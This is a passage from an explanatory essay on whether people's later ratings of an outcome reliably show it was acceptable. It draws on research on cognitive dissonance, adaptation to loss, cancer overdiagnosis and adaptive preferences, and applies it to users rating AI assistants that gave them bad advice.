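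Suppose 100 people rate a kettle and a toaster, and all of them give both products a 5. These ratings are partly random, because people may be tired or distracted. Suppose 50 of them actually like the kettle at 6 and the toaster at 4, and the other 50 have the opposite preference. Each person then chooses the product they really prefer and rates both again. The random errors average out in the second ratings, so the chosen product gets an average of 6 and the rejected one gets 4. Nobody has changed their mind, but the average gap has grown from 0 to 2, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that choosing made people exaggerate the difference.

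The same artefact could produce all of Brehm's results. It is strongest when two products start with similar ratings, because the choice reveals most about which one the person really prefers. It disappears when people receive a gift, because they haven't made a choice that could reveal their preferences. So Brehm's comparison groups don't rule it out.

Chen and Risen's remedy was to add a group who rate the products twice before choosing. In the example, this group's gap also grows from 0 to 2, although the choice comes too late to have caused it. If the gap grows to 2.5 among people who choose after the first rating and before the second, choosing caused the extra 0.5. When Chen and Risen ran an experiment like this, the gap did widen among people who hadn't yet chosen.

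Other researchers have removed the artefact by making sure the choice can't reveal a preference. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked people to choose between two holiday destinations whose names supposedly flashed up too quickly to read. In fact the screen showed only nonsense, and the researchers decided which destination each person had "chosen". People still rated that destination higher afterwards, but not when they believed a computer had made the choice.

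*Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) then combined 43 studies that avoid the artefact, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of $d = 0.40$. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) found that the change was still present two and a half to three years later, though only for choices that people remembered making.

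The free-choice effect is better supported than the effect of choice on essay writers. The two findings are compatible, because picking the better of two attractive holidays is quite unlike agreeing to argue for something you dislike. But participants in the free-choice studies typically chose between two things they wanted, and neither then turned out badly.

### The doomsday group

Long before most of these experiments, Festinger described a real case in which people seemed to defend a belief after its prediction failed. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), which he wrote with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is about a group around Dorothy Martin, a woman from near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer just before it. Neither happened. According to the book, Martin then announced that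 the group had spread so much light that the flood had been cancelled, and the members, who had previously avoided publicity, began eagerly seeking converts.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, checked this account against newly opened research notes and magazines of the time. He found that the group had been looking for converts all along. Its members had published in magazines, planned a book and tried hard to win over teenagers who visited the house. Martin had received several messages in the spring telling her to spread the word. In early December she spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and *When Prophecy Fails* treats this as a sign of how little the group was recruiting. Yet it presents a similar lecture she gave to an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of recruitment.

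The researchers had also interfered. Riecken had let the group treat him as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, one of her closest followers, went after him. When Riecken said he was struggling with doubt and asked for help, Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone, and Martin, visibly cheered, wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Laughead's reply and Martin's message are among the book's best evidence of rationalization, and Riecken, one of its authors, had prompted both.

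The group soon broke up. By 1955 Martin was telling a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Kelly also lists several later studies of religious groups whose predictions failed. Most found that recruitment and enthusiasm fell afterwards.

Some writers doubt that this ruins the theory. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas agrees there were ethical problems but thinks Kelly focuses too much on recruitment, given that the leading members' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. The QOSHE column points out that Festinger never claimed beliefs always grow stronger after a failure or stay that way, and that the theory now rests on experiments instead. It cites a 1975 experiment in which Christians who believed an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later became more certain of his divinity.

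Martin's 1955 remark could itself be a rationalization. Kelly rightly counts it as giving up the prophecy, but Martin also seems to have revised her account of what she had expected, so that less seemed to have gone wrong. She continued to believe that extraterrestrials sent her messages. People can evidently drop a particular claim while still trusting its source, and a user might do the same with an AI assistant after one piece of bad advice.

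### Restrictions that people cannot escape

Alan chose to follow the assistant's advice, but many people have no say over the AI systems that affect them. Research on new laws and rules suggests that people may come to accept such systems too, if they believe they can't avoid them.

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) addresses two findings that seemed to contradict each other. Some psychologists had found that people make the best of a restriction, while others had found reactance, which means wanting something more when somebody tries to take it away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons suspected that people's response depends on how certain the restriction is.

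In the first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that this would definitely happen. Others read that it would happen only if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who were told the change was certain liked lower limits more than students who read only the experts' view. Students who were told it was probable liked them less, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both differences appeared only among students who drove often.

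The second experiment tested whether a law that is certain to pass just sounds like a better law. In it, 258 Americans read about a ban on using phones while driving, either in the United States or in India. When the ban was certain, those who read about the American ban said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them than those who read about the Indian ban did. When there was even a small chance that officials would reject the ban, they said it mattered more. The information about the law's merits was the same for both countries, so it can't explain the difference. Still, these experiments had only about 25 to 32 people per group, which isn't much better than the studies that Sleegers and colleagues criticise. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalize a restriction that was sudden or abhorrent enough.

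Studies of real events support this. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) compared attitudes in the days just before and just after a change took effect. Once it had, San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably, as Ontarians did a ban on smoking in certain places and Americans did Donald Trump's presidency.

These field studies come closer than the essay experiments to measuring a rating shift, in which people judge more kindly without having learned anything new. Everybody had known for some time that Trump would take office, and a few days left little time for new facts to emerge or feelings to fade. Some people may still have learned from the first days, for example that going without bottled water was easier than they had feared. The studies also cover only the first few days of a new situation, while Alan's survey came a year after his loss.

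### What this suggests about harm from AI

What follows is inference, because participants in the experiments above never had to judge an AI system that had harmed them, and most of the experiments involved no real harm. But the results suggest where to look for excuses and roughly how large an effect to expect.

The essay effect in the 2024 replication was about half a point on a nine-point scale, or roughly a quarter of a star on a five-star scale. Alan's imagined rating shift was two stars. Living with a loss for a year might well change someone more than five minutes of writing did, but the replication is not evidence that a two-star shift is typical.

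Having chosen an AI system is a weaker reason to expect people to excuse its harms than textbooks imply. Based on the free-choice studies, a person who picked one assistant over a close rival may come to like it a little more. It is unclear whether this liking would survive a serious loss, especially since the person could blame the assistant. Some users do justify continuing to use AI after it has failed them, but their explanations don't show whether they do so because they chose it.

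Effort should have a larger effect on a company that spent a year rebuilding its customer service around an AI system than on someone who typed a single question, because the company has more to justify. However, the classic evidence for this effect is old and small in scale, and nobody has tested it as thoroughly as Vaidis and colleagues tested induced compliance.

Public commitment could add to the pressure. A manager who announced the new system to the whole company would find it awkward to report that it had been wrongly refusing refunds. But Laughead's speech is poor evidence of a change of belief, given who asked for it. The manager, too, might defend the system in public while privately thinking it was a disaster. An overseer who relies on the manager's report would be misled whether or not the manager believed it.

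There is somewhat better evidence that people come to favour what they cannot escape. Suppose two hospitals introduce the same AI system for planning shifts, and it makes the same mistakes in both. One hospital tells its nurses that the system is permanent, and the other calls it a trial that management will probably extend. Going by Laurin's results, nurses at the first hospital should rate the system more favourably. An overseer comparing the ratings could easily conclude that the first hospital had the better system.

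Most people who use a chatbot are in neither position, because they can stop whenever they like. But they can't undo harm that has already happened. Alan could delete the assistant, but the $3,000 would still be gone. If people mainly make peace with what they can't change, as research on the "psychological immune system" also suggests, he has a reason to decide that the loss was not so bad, but much less reason to decide that the assistant was any good. If the developer asked him to rate how things turned out and whether he would trust the assistant again, he might give four stars for the first and one for the second.

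## How people adapt to lasting harm and explain it

Most people feel better some months after a loss, often sooner than they expected. This could weaken oversight, because someone who no longer minds a harm may judge it less harshly or not report it. But people can feel better after a loss without thinking well of whatever caused it, and most of the research measures only how they feel.

### The psychological immune system

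Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (*Immune Neglect*, 1998) use the term "psychological immune system" for all the ways people protect themselves from feeling too bad, including rationalization and dissonance reduction. They think it works best when people don't notice it. For example, someone might believe they never really loved the spouse who left them, until a friend mentions the 47 love sonnets they wrote. Because people don't notice the process, they leave it out when they predict how a bad event will make them feel, which Gilbert and colleagues call immune neglect.

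In one of their six studies, 91 women students applied for a small job that paid $25. Each answered interview questions into a microphone and was told that business students were listening in another room. Half believed that one person would decide, using questions that had little to do with the job. The other half believed that three people would decide using relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if all three independently agreed. Everyone then received a rejection letter. About half of the women had first predicted how they would feel, and the table shows their answers as changes from their happiness on arrival, on a ten-point scale.

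| Decision | Predicted, at once | Felt, at once | Predicted, after 10 minutes | Felt, after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −2.11 | −0.68 | −2.00 | −1.26 |
| Unfair | −2.10 | −0.40 | −1.90 | 0.00 |

The women in both groups expected their happiness to fall by about two points, and it fell by less. Ten minutes later, those with the unfair judge felt as happy as when they arrived, while those with the fair panel were still more than a point less happy. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that an unfair rejection is easier to explain away and that the women hadn't foreseen this. The evidence that they hadn't foreseen it is weaker, because the overall test of whether fairness affected predictions and feelings differently over time was not statistically significant. Losing $25 is also much less serious than a lasting harm.

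The women with the unfair judge presumably recovered by deciding that the judge's opinion was worthless. In a similar study, students with a high opinion of themselves received a mediocre personality assessment. Five minutes later, they were happier if they believed a computer had produced it (5.31 out of 7) than if they believed two clinicians had (3.80), though this comparison included only 18 students. So a person can get over a harm by thinking less of its source. Someone who loses money because of an AI assistant might feel better after deciding that the assistant is useless, and give it a one-star rating.

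Gilbert and colleagues' study of an election found the opposite. Texans who had just voted for Ann Richards as governor in 1994 rated her opponent, George W. Bush, 2.93 out of 7, and expected to rate him the same if he won. A month after he won, they rated him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his record as governor can't explain the rise. It resembles the shifts in opinion when a new policy takes effect. The study was tiny, and the article gives the number of these voters as 10 in one place and 15 in another. Still, the contrast with the job study makes sense, because voters have to live under a governor for years, whereas people can dismiss a judge they will never meet again.

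Later research also finds the basic forecasting error. The Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2022) concludes that people are good at predicting whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but overestimate by how much. The psychological immune system is only one possible reason. People who imagine a loss also tend to forget that the rest of their life will go on and distract them from it.

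This complicates the idea of a rating shift, which compares a later rating with the person's earlier standards. Before her quarrel, Ruth would have called losing her friend a disaster. If she meant that she would be miserable for years, she was probably wrong, and her milder later rating partly corrects that forecast. But she may have meant that the friendship was worth a great deal to her, and her quick recovery doesn't make that false. Researchers who record people's standards in advance should therefore ask separately how bad a loss would be and how bad they would feel.

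### How an explained event fades

*Explaining Away* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) gives a more detailed account of why feelings fade. People attend to an event if it matters to them and they don't yet understand it. They react to it emotionally and try to explain it. If they succeed, they think about it less often, and it upsets them less when they do think about it. Explaining an event here includes working out both why it happened and what it means for their goals and their idea of themselves.

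An explanation that satisfies a person can calm them even if it is wrong. Wilson and Gilbert imagine two people who are equally surprised when a tornado destroys their homes. One finds the loss easier to explain, perhaps as God's will, and so is less upset. Similarly, Colin's theory that the assistant had read an old version of the bond's terms would calm him just as well if it were false.

Studies of bereavement fit this account. People who haven't made sense of a death think about it more and recover more slowly than those who have. But the direction of cause is unclear, since people who are already recovering may find it easier to see some meaning in the loss. The account also makes a more distinctive prediction, that explaining a happy event dulls the pleasure. *Explaining Away* notes that virtually all earlier tests had looked only at bad events.

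If the account is right, anyone who relies on complaints may miss some of the most useful ones. Colin has thought harder than most about what went wrong, so his report might be unusually useful to the developer. But now that he has an explanation, he has less reason to think about the charge and probably less reason to report it.

### Choices that people can't undo

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested whether people like an outcome more when they cannot change it. They taught Harvard students to print two of their own photographs, then asked them to give one up. Some students had a few days to swap the prints, while others had to make a final choice. Days later, the students who could not swap had come to prefer the print they kept more strongly than those who could. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

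Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment, with art posters, to rule out the possibility that students who knew they couldn't change their minds had simply chosen more carefully. This time, people learned whether their choice was final only after they had made it. Each person ranked nine posters and then chose between their third and fourth favourites. Fifteen minutes later, the chosen poster had risen by an average of 0.71 places among the 14 people who had to keep it and slipped by 0.07 among the 15 who could exchange it. Yet when Gilbert and Ebert described the two versions to 89 other students, 66.3% said they would rather be in the one that allowed exchanges.

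Other researchers have found much the same, with some exceptions. In *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2022) asked 130 students in Shanghai to choose a job candidate. Those who could revise their decision became less satisfied with it, although only three of them changed it. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, calls the evidence unequivocal.

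That seems too strong. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes Rebecca Shiner's 2015 rerun of the poster experiment. People who usually settle for "good enough" were happier with a final choice, but people who always look for the best option were happier when they could exchange the poster. *Reversibility* (Ang, Liu and Davvetas, 2020) found a weaker effect when people chose by taste rather than by quality. This is puzzling, since choosing a poster is surely a matter of taste.

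Attention is a likely mechanism. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reports three studies in which people more easily thought of the chosen option's good points after a final choice, but tended to think of its bad points after a reversible one. For an overseer, a user who can still get a refund may therefore be a better critic than one who can't. But everyone in these experiments was choosing between acceptable options, and nobody was harmed.

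Research on patients comes closer to real harm. In 2009 the psychologist Dylan Smith and colleagues reported on people who had recently had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Over six months, people with a permanent colostomy became more satisfied with their lives, while people who expected surgeons to reverse theirs did not. The two groups had different medical problems, so permanence may not fully explain the difference, but hoping for a reversal may have kept some patients from getting used to their situation.

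### How complete is adaptation?

In a famous 1978 study, 29 people paralysed in accidents were less happy than the comparison group, though the gap was smaller than most readers would guess. The study's 22 lottery winners were no happier than their neighbours. These results helped to spread the idea, which psychologists once accepted, that people adapt to almost anything.

Gilbert and colleagues' own evidence on careers is similarly ambiguous. They asked junior academics to predict their happiness in the first five years after failing to get tenure (a permanent post). The average prediction was 3.42 out of 7, whereas people who had failed in the last five years reported 4.71. Those who had succeeded reported 5.24. The difference between those who succeeded and those who failed was not statistically significant, but the recent failure group had only seven people, so the study could easily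 have missed a real difference.

Comparisons like these also can't show how happy people were before the event, but panel studies can, because they survey the same people every year. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used a German panel to follow 679 people who became disabled, for about seven years before and seven years after. He also used a smaller British panel. Life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little. In 2008 the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, also using British data, estimated a larger but still partial recovery of 30% to 50% of the initial loss, with less recovery from more severe disabilities.

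In 2004, Lucas and other researchers analysed 15 years of German data and found that people also don't fully adapt to losing a job. Their life satisfaction dropped sharply when they became unemployed. On average, it then rose but stayed below its old level, even after they found work again.

Recurring harms therefore seem hard to adapt to. A disability or a shortage of money causes new problems every week, whereas Bea paid her exit charge once. The fair rejection in Gilbert and colleagues' job study suggests that people also take longer to recover from harms they can't explain away. The same may be true of harms that are nobody's fault. In another of their studies, women read about a baby's accidental death and became more upset when the parents and babysitter had done everything right than when those adults had been careless. But the baby in the careless version was also severely ill, so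 blame may not explain the difference.

Applied to AI, this suggests that people would get over a single bad answer more readily than, say, months of job rejections from a screening tool, and that a harm may stay painful while the person waits for an appeal or a refund.

### Two identical scores

A person whose score returns fully to its old level may not have recovered. Suppose Hannah rates her quality of life at 7 out of 10. She then develops severe arthritis, and a year later she can barely climb the stairs, but she again answers 7. Any of the three kinds of response shift could produce the second 7.

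With recalibration, Hannah's standard for each score has changed. A 7 used to mean a few aches, and now it means a day when she can dress herself. She would score about 4 on her old scale, so a doctor who compares the two scores would miss a serious decline.

With reprioritization, the parts of her life have changed in importance. Suppose her score is a weighted average of how well she can walk and how much she enjoys her friends. Before the illness, she gives walking 6 and friends 8, and counts them equally:

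$$0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 8 = 7$$

A year later her walking has dropped to 3, but it now has only a fifth of the weight:

$$0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 8 = 7$$

With reconceptualization, she has changed what she counts as quality of life. She used to count only what she could do, but now she also counts feeling close to her sister, who visits every day, and that closeness makes up for her trouble with the stairs.

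If Hannah has recalibrated, she is worse off even by what she herself cares about, though her second score is still 7. After reprioritization or reconceptualization, her life may be as good as before, given what she now cares about. But her doctor can't tell from either score whether the treatment is protecting her joints, and should time her on the stairs to find out. Some researchers instead ask patients to re-rate their earlier state by their current standards, but patients may misremember that state.

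The same doubt applies to studies of adaptation, because some of the reported recovery could be recalibration. It is a weaker objection to the lasting losses in the panel studies. If disabled people have lowered their idea of a good life and still report being less satisfied, their real loss is probably larger than the measured one.

### The popularity paradox

Cancer screening is a difficult case because the harm it causes can make people support it. Screening tests people who have no symptoms. It can find cancers that would have killed them, but it also finds some that would never have caused trouble, which is called overdiagnosis. Such a diagnosis is correct, but the surgery, radiotherapy or chemotherapy that follows does the patient no good.

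*O paradoxo da popularidade no rastreamento mamográfico e a prevenção quaternária* (Tesser, 2023), an essay on breast screening, describes a vicious circle. A woman whose cancer was harmless has treatment, stays well and concludes that screening saved her life. She tells other people, more of them go for screening, and doctors overdiagnose more of them. Earlier writers on screening named this the popularity paradox.

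How much this matters depends on how common overdiagnosis is, and experts disagree sharply about that. According to Tesser, estimates for breast screening range from 0 to 50%. They differ partly because they are percentages of different groups of cancers. Tesser puts overdiagnosis at 20% or more of all breast cancers among women invited for screening, but at 30% to 50% of the cancers that screening finds.

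The deeper disagreement is about why cancer diagnoses rise once screening begins. In *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis*, an opinion piece, the thoracic surgeon Grannis (2026) argues that a rise is to be expected because screening finds cancers years before they would have caused symptoms. If that were the whole explanation, diagnoses should later fall by a similar amount among women too old for screening, because doctors would already have found their cancers. Tesser says this fall has not appeared. Grannis replies that deaths from the main screened cancers have fallen steadily in the United States since 1990, but Tesser attributes such improvements mostly to better treatment.

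Later evidence has not supported some high estimates of overdiagnosis. Grannis notes that in 2007 the researcher Gilbert Welch and others suggested that up to 80% of lung cancers found by CT scans might be overdiagnosed. A large trial later found only 1% more lung cancers in its CT group. The two percentages don't quite measure the same thing, and the trial's comparison group had chest X-rays, but the gap is still very large. Grannis still refers to "the real risk of overdiagnosis", despite the paper's title.

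Official leaflets in England, Brazil and Canada say that breast screening overdiagnoses three women for each death it prevents. From this, Tesser calculates that a diagnosis through screening has a 25% chance of helping and a 75% chance of harming. But that leaves out women who would have been diagnosed later anyway and whose survival doesn't depend on early detection. If 30 of every 100 women diagnosed through screening are overdiagnosed, the same ratio implies that 10 avoid death and the other 60 are neither overdiagnosed nor saved by screening.

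Suppose Irene is one of the 30. She had surgery and radiotherapy, has had chest pain ever since, and gives the screening programme five stars. She is mostly not excusing the harm, because she has no way of knowing that there was anything to excuse. *Walking the tightrope* (McCaffery, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) points out that overdiagnosis usually shows up only in figures for whole populations, so nobody can say whether a particular patient was overdiagnosed. Anyone with Irene's knowledge and her earlier standards would also rate the programme highly. Her rating shift is therefore close to zero, and her rating is wrong because she lacks information. Even her cheerfulness about the pain may involve no rationalization, since she thinks the treatment saved her life and the pain is minor by comparison.

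Irene could begin to rationalize once she learns the odds. An equally informed person would say that screening might have saved her, harmed her, or made no difference, and that she will never know which. If Irene understands this but insists that her cancer was certainly the deadly kind, she is claiming more than anyone could know, perhaps because the alternative is too painful. An interviewer would have to check that she understands, because McCaffery and colleagues report that only 29% of women who received a carefully designed leaflet grasped both the idea of overdiagnosis and the numbers. They also warn that telling people about overdiagnosis after they have had treatment could hurt them.

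Learning about overdiagnosis does change some people's minds before screening. In the trial of that leaflet, which included 879 women approaching 50, 74% of those who read about overdiagnosis intended to have screening, compared with 87% of the others. So some people probably support screening because they don't know about this harm. But these women had no diagnosis to come to terms with, and women who have been treated might react quite differently.

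Doctors may not be much better placed to notice the problem. Tesser argues, without direct evidence on what doctors believe, that their experience is almost bound to make screening look good. A surgeon might see 100 patients a year, 20 of them with advanced cancer. If screening adds 50 patients whose cancers are harmless, the surgeon still sees 20 advanced cases, but they make up about 13% of the total rather than 20%, and a larger share of patients do well. The surgeon couldn't tell from experience or from patients' thanks that 50 people had treatment they didn't need. Someone would have to compare screened and unscreened populations over many years to find that out.

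## Whether later approval shows that an outcome was acceptable

Irene approves of breast screening partly because she can't know what it did to her. But an outcome can be unacceptable even when the person affected knows exactly what happened, has thought about it calmly and is reasonably glad that things turned out this way. Philosophers disagree about when a person's gladness shows that an outcome was acceptable, given that this person is the one who has to live with it.

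### "I'll be glad I did it"

Harman (2009) starts *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, so she concluded that she should. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which needn't involve feeling happy.

Harman also applies this seemingly good reasoning to a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that motherhood would make it much harder to get a good education, and that motherhood would be easier when she was older. She also knows that she would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited. The same reasoning seems to imply that she should conceive now, but Harman takes it as obvious that she should wait.

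To find the mistake, Harman fills in the missing steps:

1. I will be glad that I made this choice, and my gladness will be reasonable and won't come from misleading evidence.
2. If I reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and don't expect to know less or judge worse by then, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

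Step 1 excludes some easy cases, such as a drug that makes people delighted with terrible decisions. But it is true of the girl, because a mother who is glad that her child exists isn't confused or misinformed, even if she accepts that her life would have gone better had she waited. Harman says the mistake is in step 2, which she calls Reflection for Desires.

Step 2 is plausible because something similar may hold for beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with better evidence, you will think a painting is a forgery, you should think so today, because your future self is in effect an expert. But beliefs are always supposed to be true, and whether the painting is a forgery won't change overnight. What it is reasonable to prefer can change, because it depends partly on whom you love. The mother has a particular child to love at twenty but not at fourteen, so at fourteen the preference isn't yet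 reasonable for her.

A simpler diagnosis seems to be that the girl would be glad either way, because if she waits and has a son in her twenties, she will be glad about him too. Harman agrees that this shows something is wrong with her reasoning, but not what the mistake is. People who expect to be glad either way usually conclude that they can't go wrong, but this girl could still make the wrong choice.

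Asking which choice would make someone gladder doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. But Mary will be intensely glad if she has the baby and only mildly glad if she doesn't, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence does. An overseer who ranked outcomes by how glad people were would put Mary's worse choice first.

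Harman's other main case is more controversial. The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, can choose a cochlear implant, which would let him perceive speech. If they refuse it, he will probably become a happy deaf adult. Deafness will have shaped his character, and they will love him as he is and be glad they refused. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant, because she believes it is worse to be deaf. Many deaf people reject that belief, but her point about reasoning from later gladness doesn't depend on it. The parents would be glad because they love the person Stevie had become, whether or not the implant was the better choice.

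Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad is usually good evidence. In the case of the paper, the work really did matter more than the film, which is both why she should do it and why she would be glad. She lists four things that can defeat the evidence:

- The gladness is unreasonable.
- It comes from misleading evidence.
- It comes from love for, or attachment to, someone.
- It comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

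Rationalization would usually fall under the first of these. The last two are more troubling for anyone who relies on late ratings, because in those cases people can approve of a worse outcome without making an error or excusing anything.

Harman leaves open whether, conversely, some reasonable aversion makes people regret a choice that was for the best. If it doesn't, a later complaint would be somewhat better evidence of whether an outcome was acceptable than later praise would.

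### Comparing possible futures

*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) considers decisions that people make for someone else, such as those a parent makes for a child. These are closer to a developer's decisions about an assistant, which affect people who had no part in making them.

One of Howard's examples is a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old circus clown. When the clown was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and in old age the clown blessed him for it. The father loved being a clown himself, so he could perhaps have predicted his son's gratitude, but that wouldn't have justified breaking the boy's legs.

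On Howard's account, the father's mistake would be to consider only the future in which he breaks his son's legs. He should also have asked how his son would feel with his legs intact. The son would presumably have been glad of that too, and there would have been no reason to distrust his gladness. But if he had few other careers open to him, his gladness about the broken legs might only have been a way of coping. The comparison therefore favours leaving his legs alone.

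Howard proposes that a person's later attitude can justify a decision if they would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Harman's choice to work on her paper instead of seeing a film passes this test, because she would have regretted seeing the film. Stevie's case doesn't pass, because he would probably be glad either way. Howard concludes that his parents have to decide on other grounds, but doesn't assume that the two options are equally good.

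Harman trusts expected gladness unless something defeats it, whereas Howard thinks it proves nothing until someone has looked at the alternative, even where nobody's character or attachments are at stake. You might be glad that you spent an evening working on a paper, but you might have been equally glad if you had spent it with an old friend. But Howard is more willing than Harman to count attitudes that the decision itself produced. Piano lessons change what a child cares about, and it would be odd if the adult's love of music could never count in favour of the lessons.

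Howard also distinguishes being happy with a result from endorsing the decision that led to it. If a parent gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and wins, the child can enjoy the money and still think the parent was reckless. Ed could say the same about his leaking roof and the assistant's wrong advice.

### Contentment with very little

The suspicion about the clown comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. In the fable he made famous among philosophers, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, an overview by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, explains that for Elster the fox does this unconsciously, to relieve cognitive dissonance. Elster wouldn't object if the fox had deliberately developed a taste for fruit on lower branches. He objects to how the preference forms, so his objection applies even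 if the grapes really are sour.

The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who have too little. He wrote that someone who is hungry and ill can still report being happy if they have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) gives his best-known example, from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illness. A government that relied on these answers would have given the widowers priority for medical care.

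The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks Elster was wrong to focus on how preferences form. Plenty of people give up a childhood dream of becoming a great opera singer without noticing, and nobody thinks they need correcting. She cares more about whether people have come to want something they shouldn't, such as a life without health or safety. Nussbaum (2001) writes in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some preferences are "actually bad bases for social policy". But this approach requires a list of what everyone needs, and it risks being circular if the only people whose views count towards the list are those who already agree with it.

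*What are Adaptive Preferences?* addresses this problem by asking what a preference is supposed to be evidence of. Suppose one of the widows gives her food to her children because she cares about them more than about her own health. She isn't fooling herself, and given her situation, her choice may be a good guide to her interests. But it is no reason to give widows less medical care, and a government can set her answer aside for that purpose without calling her irrational. To avoid circular reasoning, the article proposes excluding people's views on an important opportunity only if they have never had it, and listening to people who have had it and still reject it.

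How often people adapt in this way is uncertain. Robeyns cites work by Tania Burchardt on people born in Britain in 1970, which found that among those who could stay in education at sixteen, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. But she also cites David Clark, who found only limited support for the idea in research on poorer countries. She also reports the philosopher Serene Khader's warning that outsiders easily see adaptation where there is none. They may mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life because it differs from their own.

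### Who is in a position to know?

People with disabilities have often heard that they can't really be as content as they say. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that this is frequently a testimonial injustice, which means believing someone less than they deserve because of prejudice. She points out that in the 1950s most people thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight. Anyone could have dismissed a happy gay man by saying he had merely adapted.

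Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, is sympathetic but separates two claims that a deaf person might make. The first is "I value being deaf", which other people should normally believe because she has lived with deafness and knows what she values. The second is "I would not have been better off if I could hear". Her experience can't settle this claim, because it compares her life with one she has never had. Hearing people who are sure that they would be less happy if they were deaf face the same limit. Similarly, Marsh is confident that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia, but doubts that he knows it.

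People can also judge their lives separately from what has happened to them. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a disorder that makes her bones break easily. She hates her disability but not her life, so an overseer who asked only about her life would not learn how she feels about her disability.

Marsh nevertheless thinks that others should be slower to doubt disabled people. If adaptation hides losses from them, it presumably hides losses from everyone else too, so doubting only disabled people is inconsistent. A sceptic who turns out to be wrong has also caused pain and shown disrespect. These arguments apply less strongly to people who took bad advice from a chatbot, since they aren't a stigmatised group. But Barnes's historical point still has some force, because an overseer who is certain that a user must be worse off could be wrong for the same reasons people in the 1950s were.

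People may be outsiders too when they judge an experience they haven't yet had. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) discusses the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument about "transformative" experiences. Someone who has never seen colour can't know what it is like to see red. Paul thinks that becoming a parent is similar, so a woman can't decide rationally whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. If Paul is right, earlier standards have less authority, because a rating given in advance might be little better than a guess.

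Harman disagrees with Paul. She says she learned a good deal about parenthood from watching a close friend, and that people can also rely on what others tell them. If everyone who opens a mysterious box calls it wonderful and seems to live a more fulfilling life afterwards, it is rational to open it. But what they say may reflect attachment, so Harman suggests asking for their reasons. If a father says his life is better because otherwise he wouldn't have had his son, he has given a reason to be glad, but hardly any evidence about which life was better. His judgement deserves more weight if he can describe what he gained and lost.

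An experience can therefore teach a person something or attach them to something, and often it does both. Their later judgment has more authority where it rests on what they learned, but not where it rests only on attachment. This affects how to measure a shift in ratings, because a judge may need to know what the experience is like to be as well informed as the person who had it. A stranger can't learn that from reading an account, so for a harm like lasting pain it would be better to ask other people who have lived with it.

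### Joel's Polish and Kate's new partner

Joel learned Polish from his grandparents and used to read Polish novels. Five years ago he started having an AI assistant translate them, and now he can't follow a page without it. He says he doesn't miss being able to read Polish, and he gives the assistant five stars.

Elster would ask whether Joel stopped caring about reading Polish because he thinks he can't recover the skill. Suppose a teacher tells him he could recover it in a month. If he signs up at once, his indifference probably depended on thinking the skill was lost. If he isn't interested, he may really not mind. Nussbaum would ask how important the skill is. Reading Polish is presumably not essential to a good life, so she could accept that Joel doesn't mind losing it. But her list includes practical reason, and she would be much less willing to accept his contentment if he had lost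 the ability to think through his own decisions.

On Howard's approach, the comparison is unlikely to settle the matter. Joel is glad now, but he would probably also have been glad to keep his Polish. It is also unclear whether he has fewer options, because the assistant lets him read Korean and Finnish novels too. He differs in this from the clown, whose father was trying to narrow his son's options.

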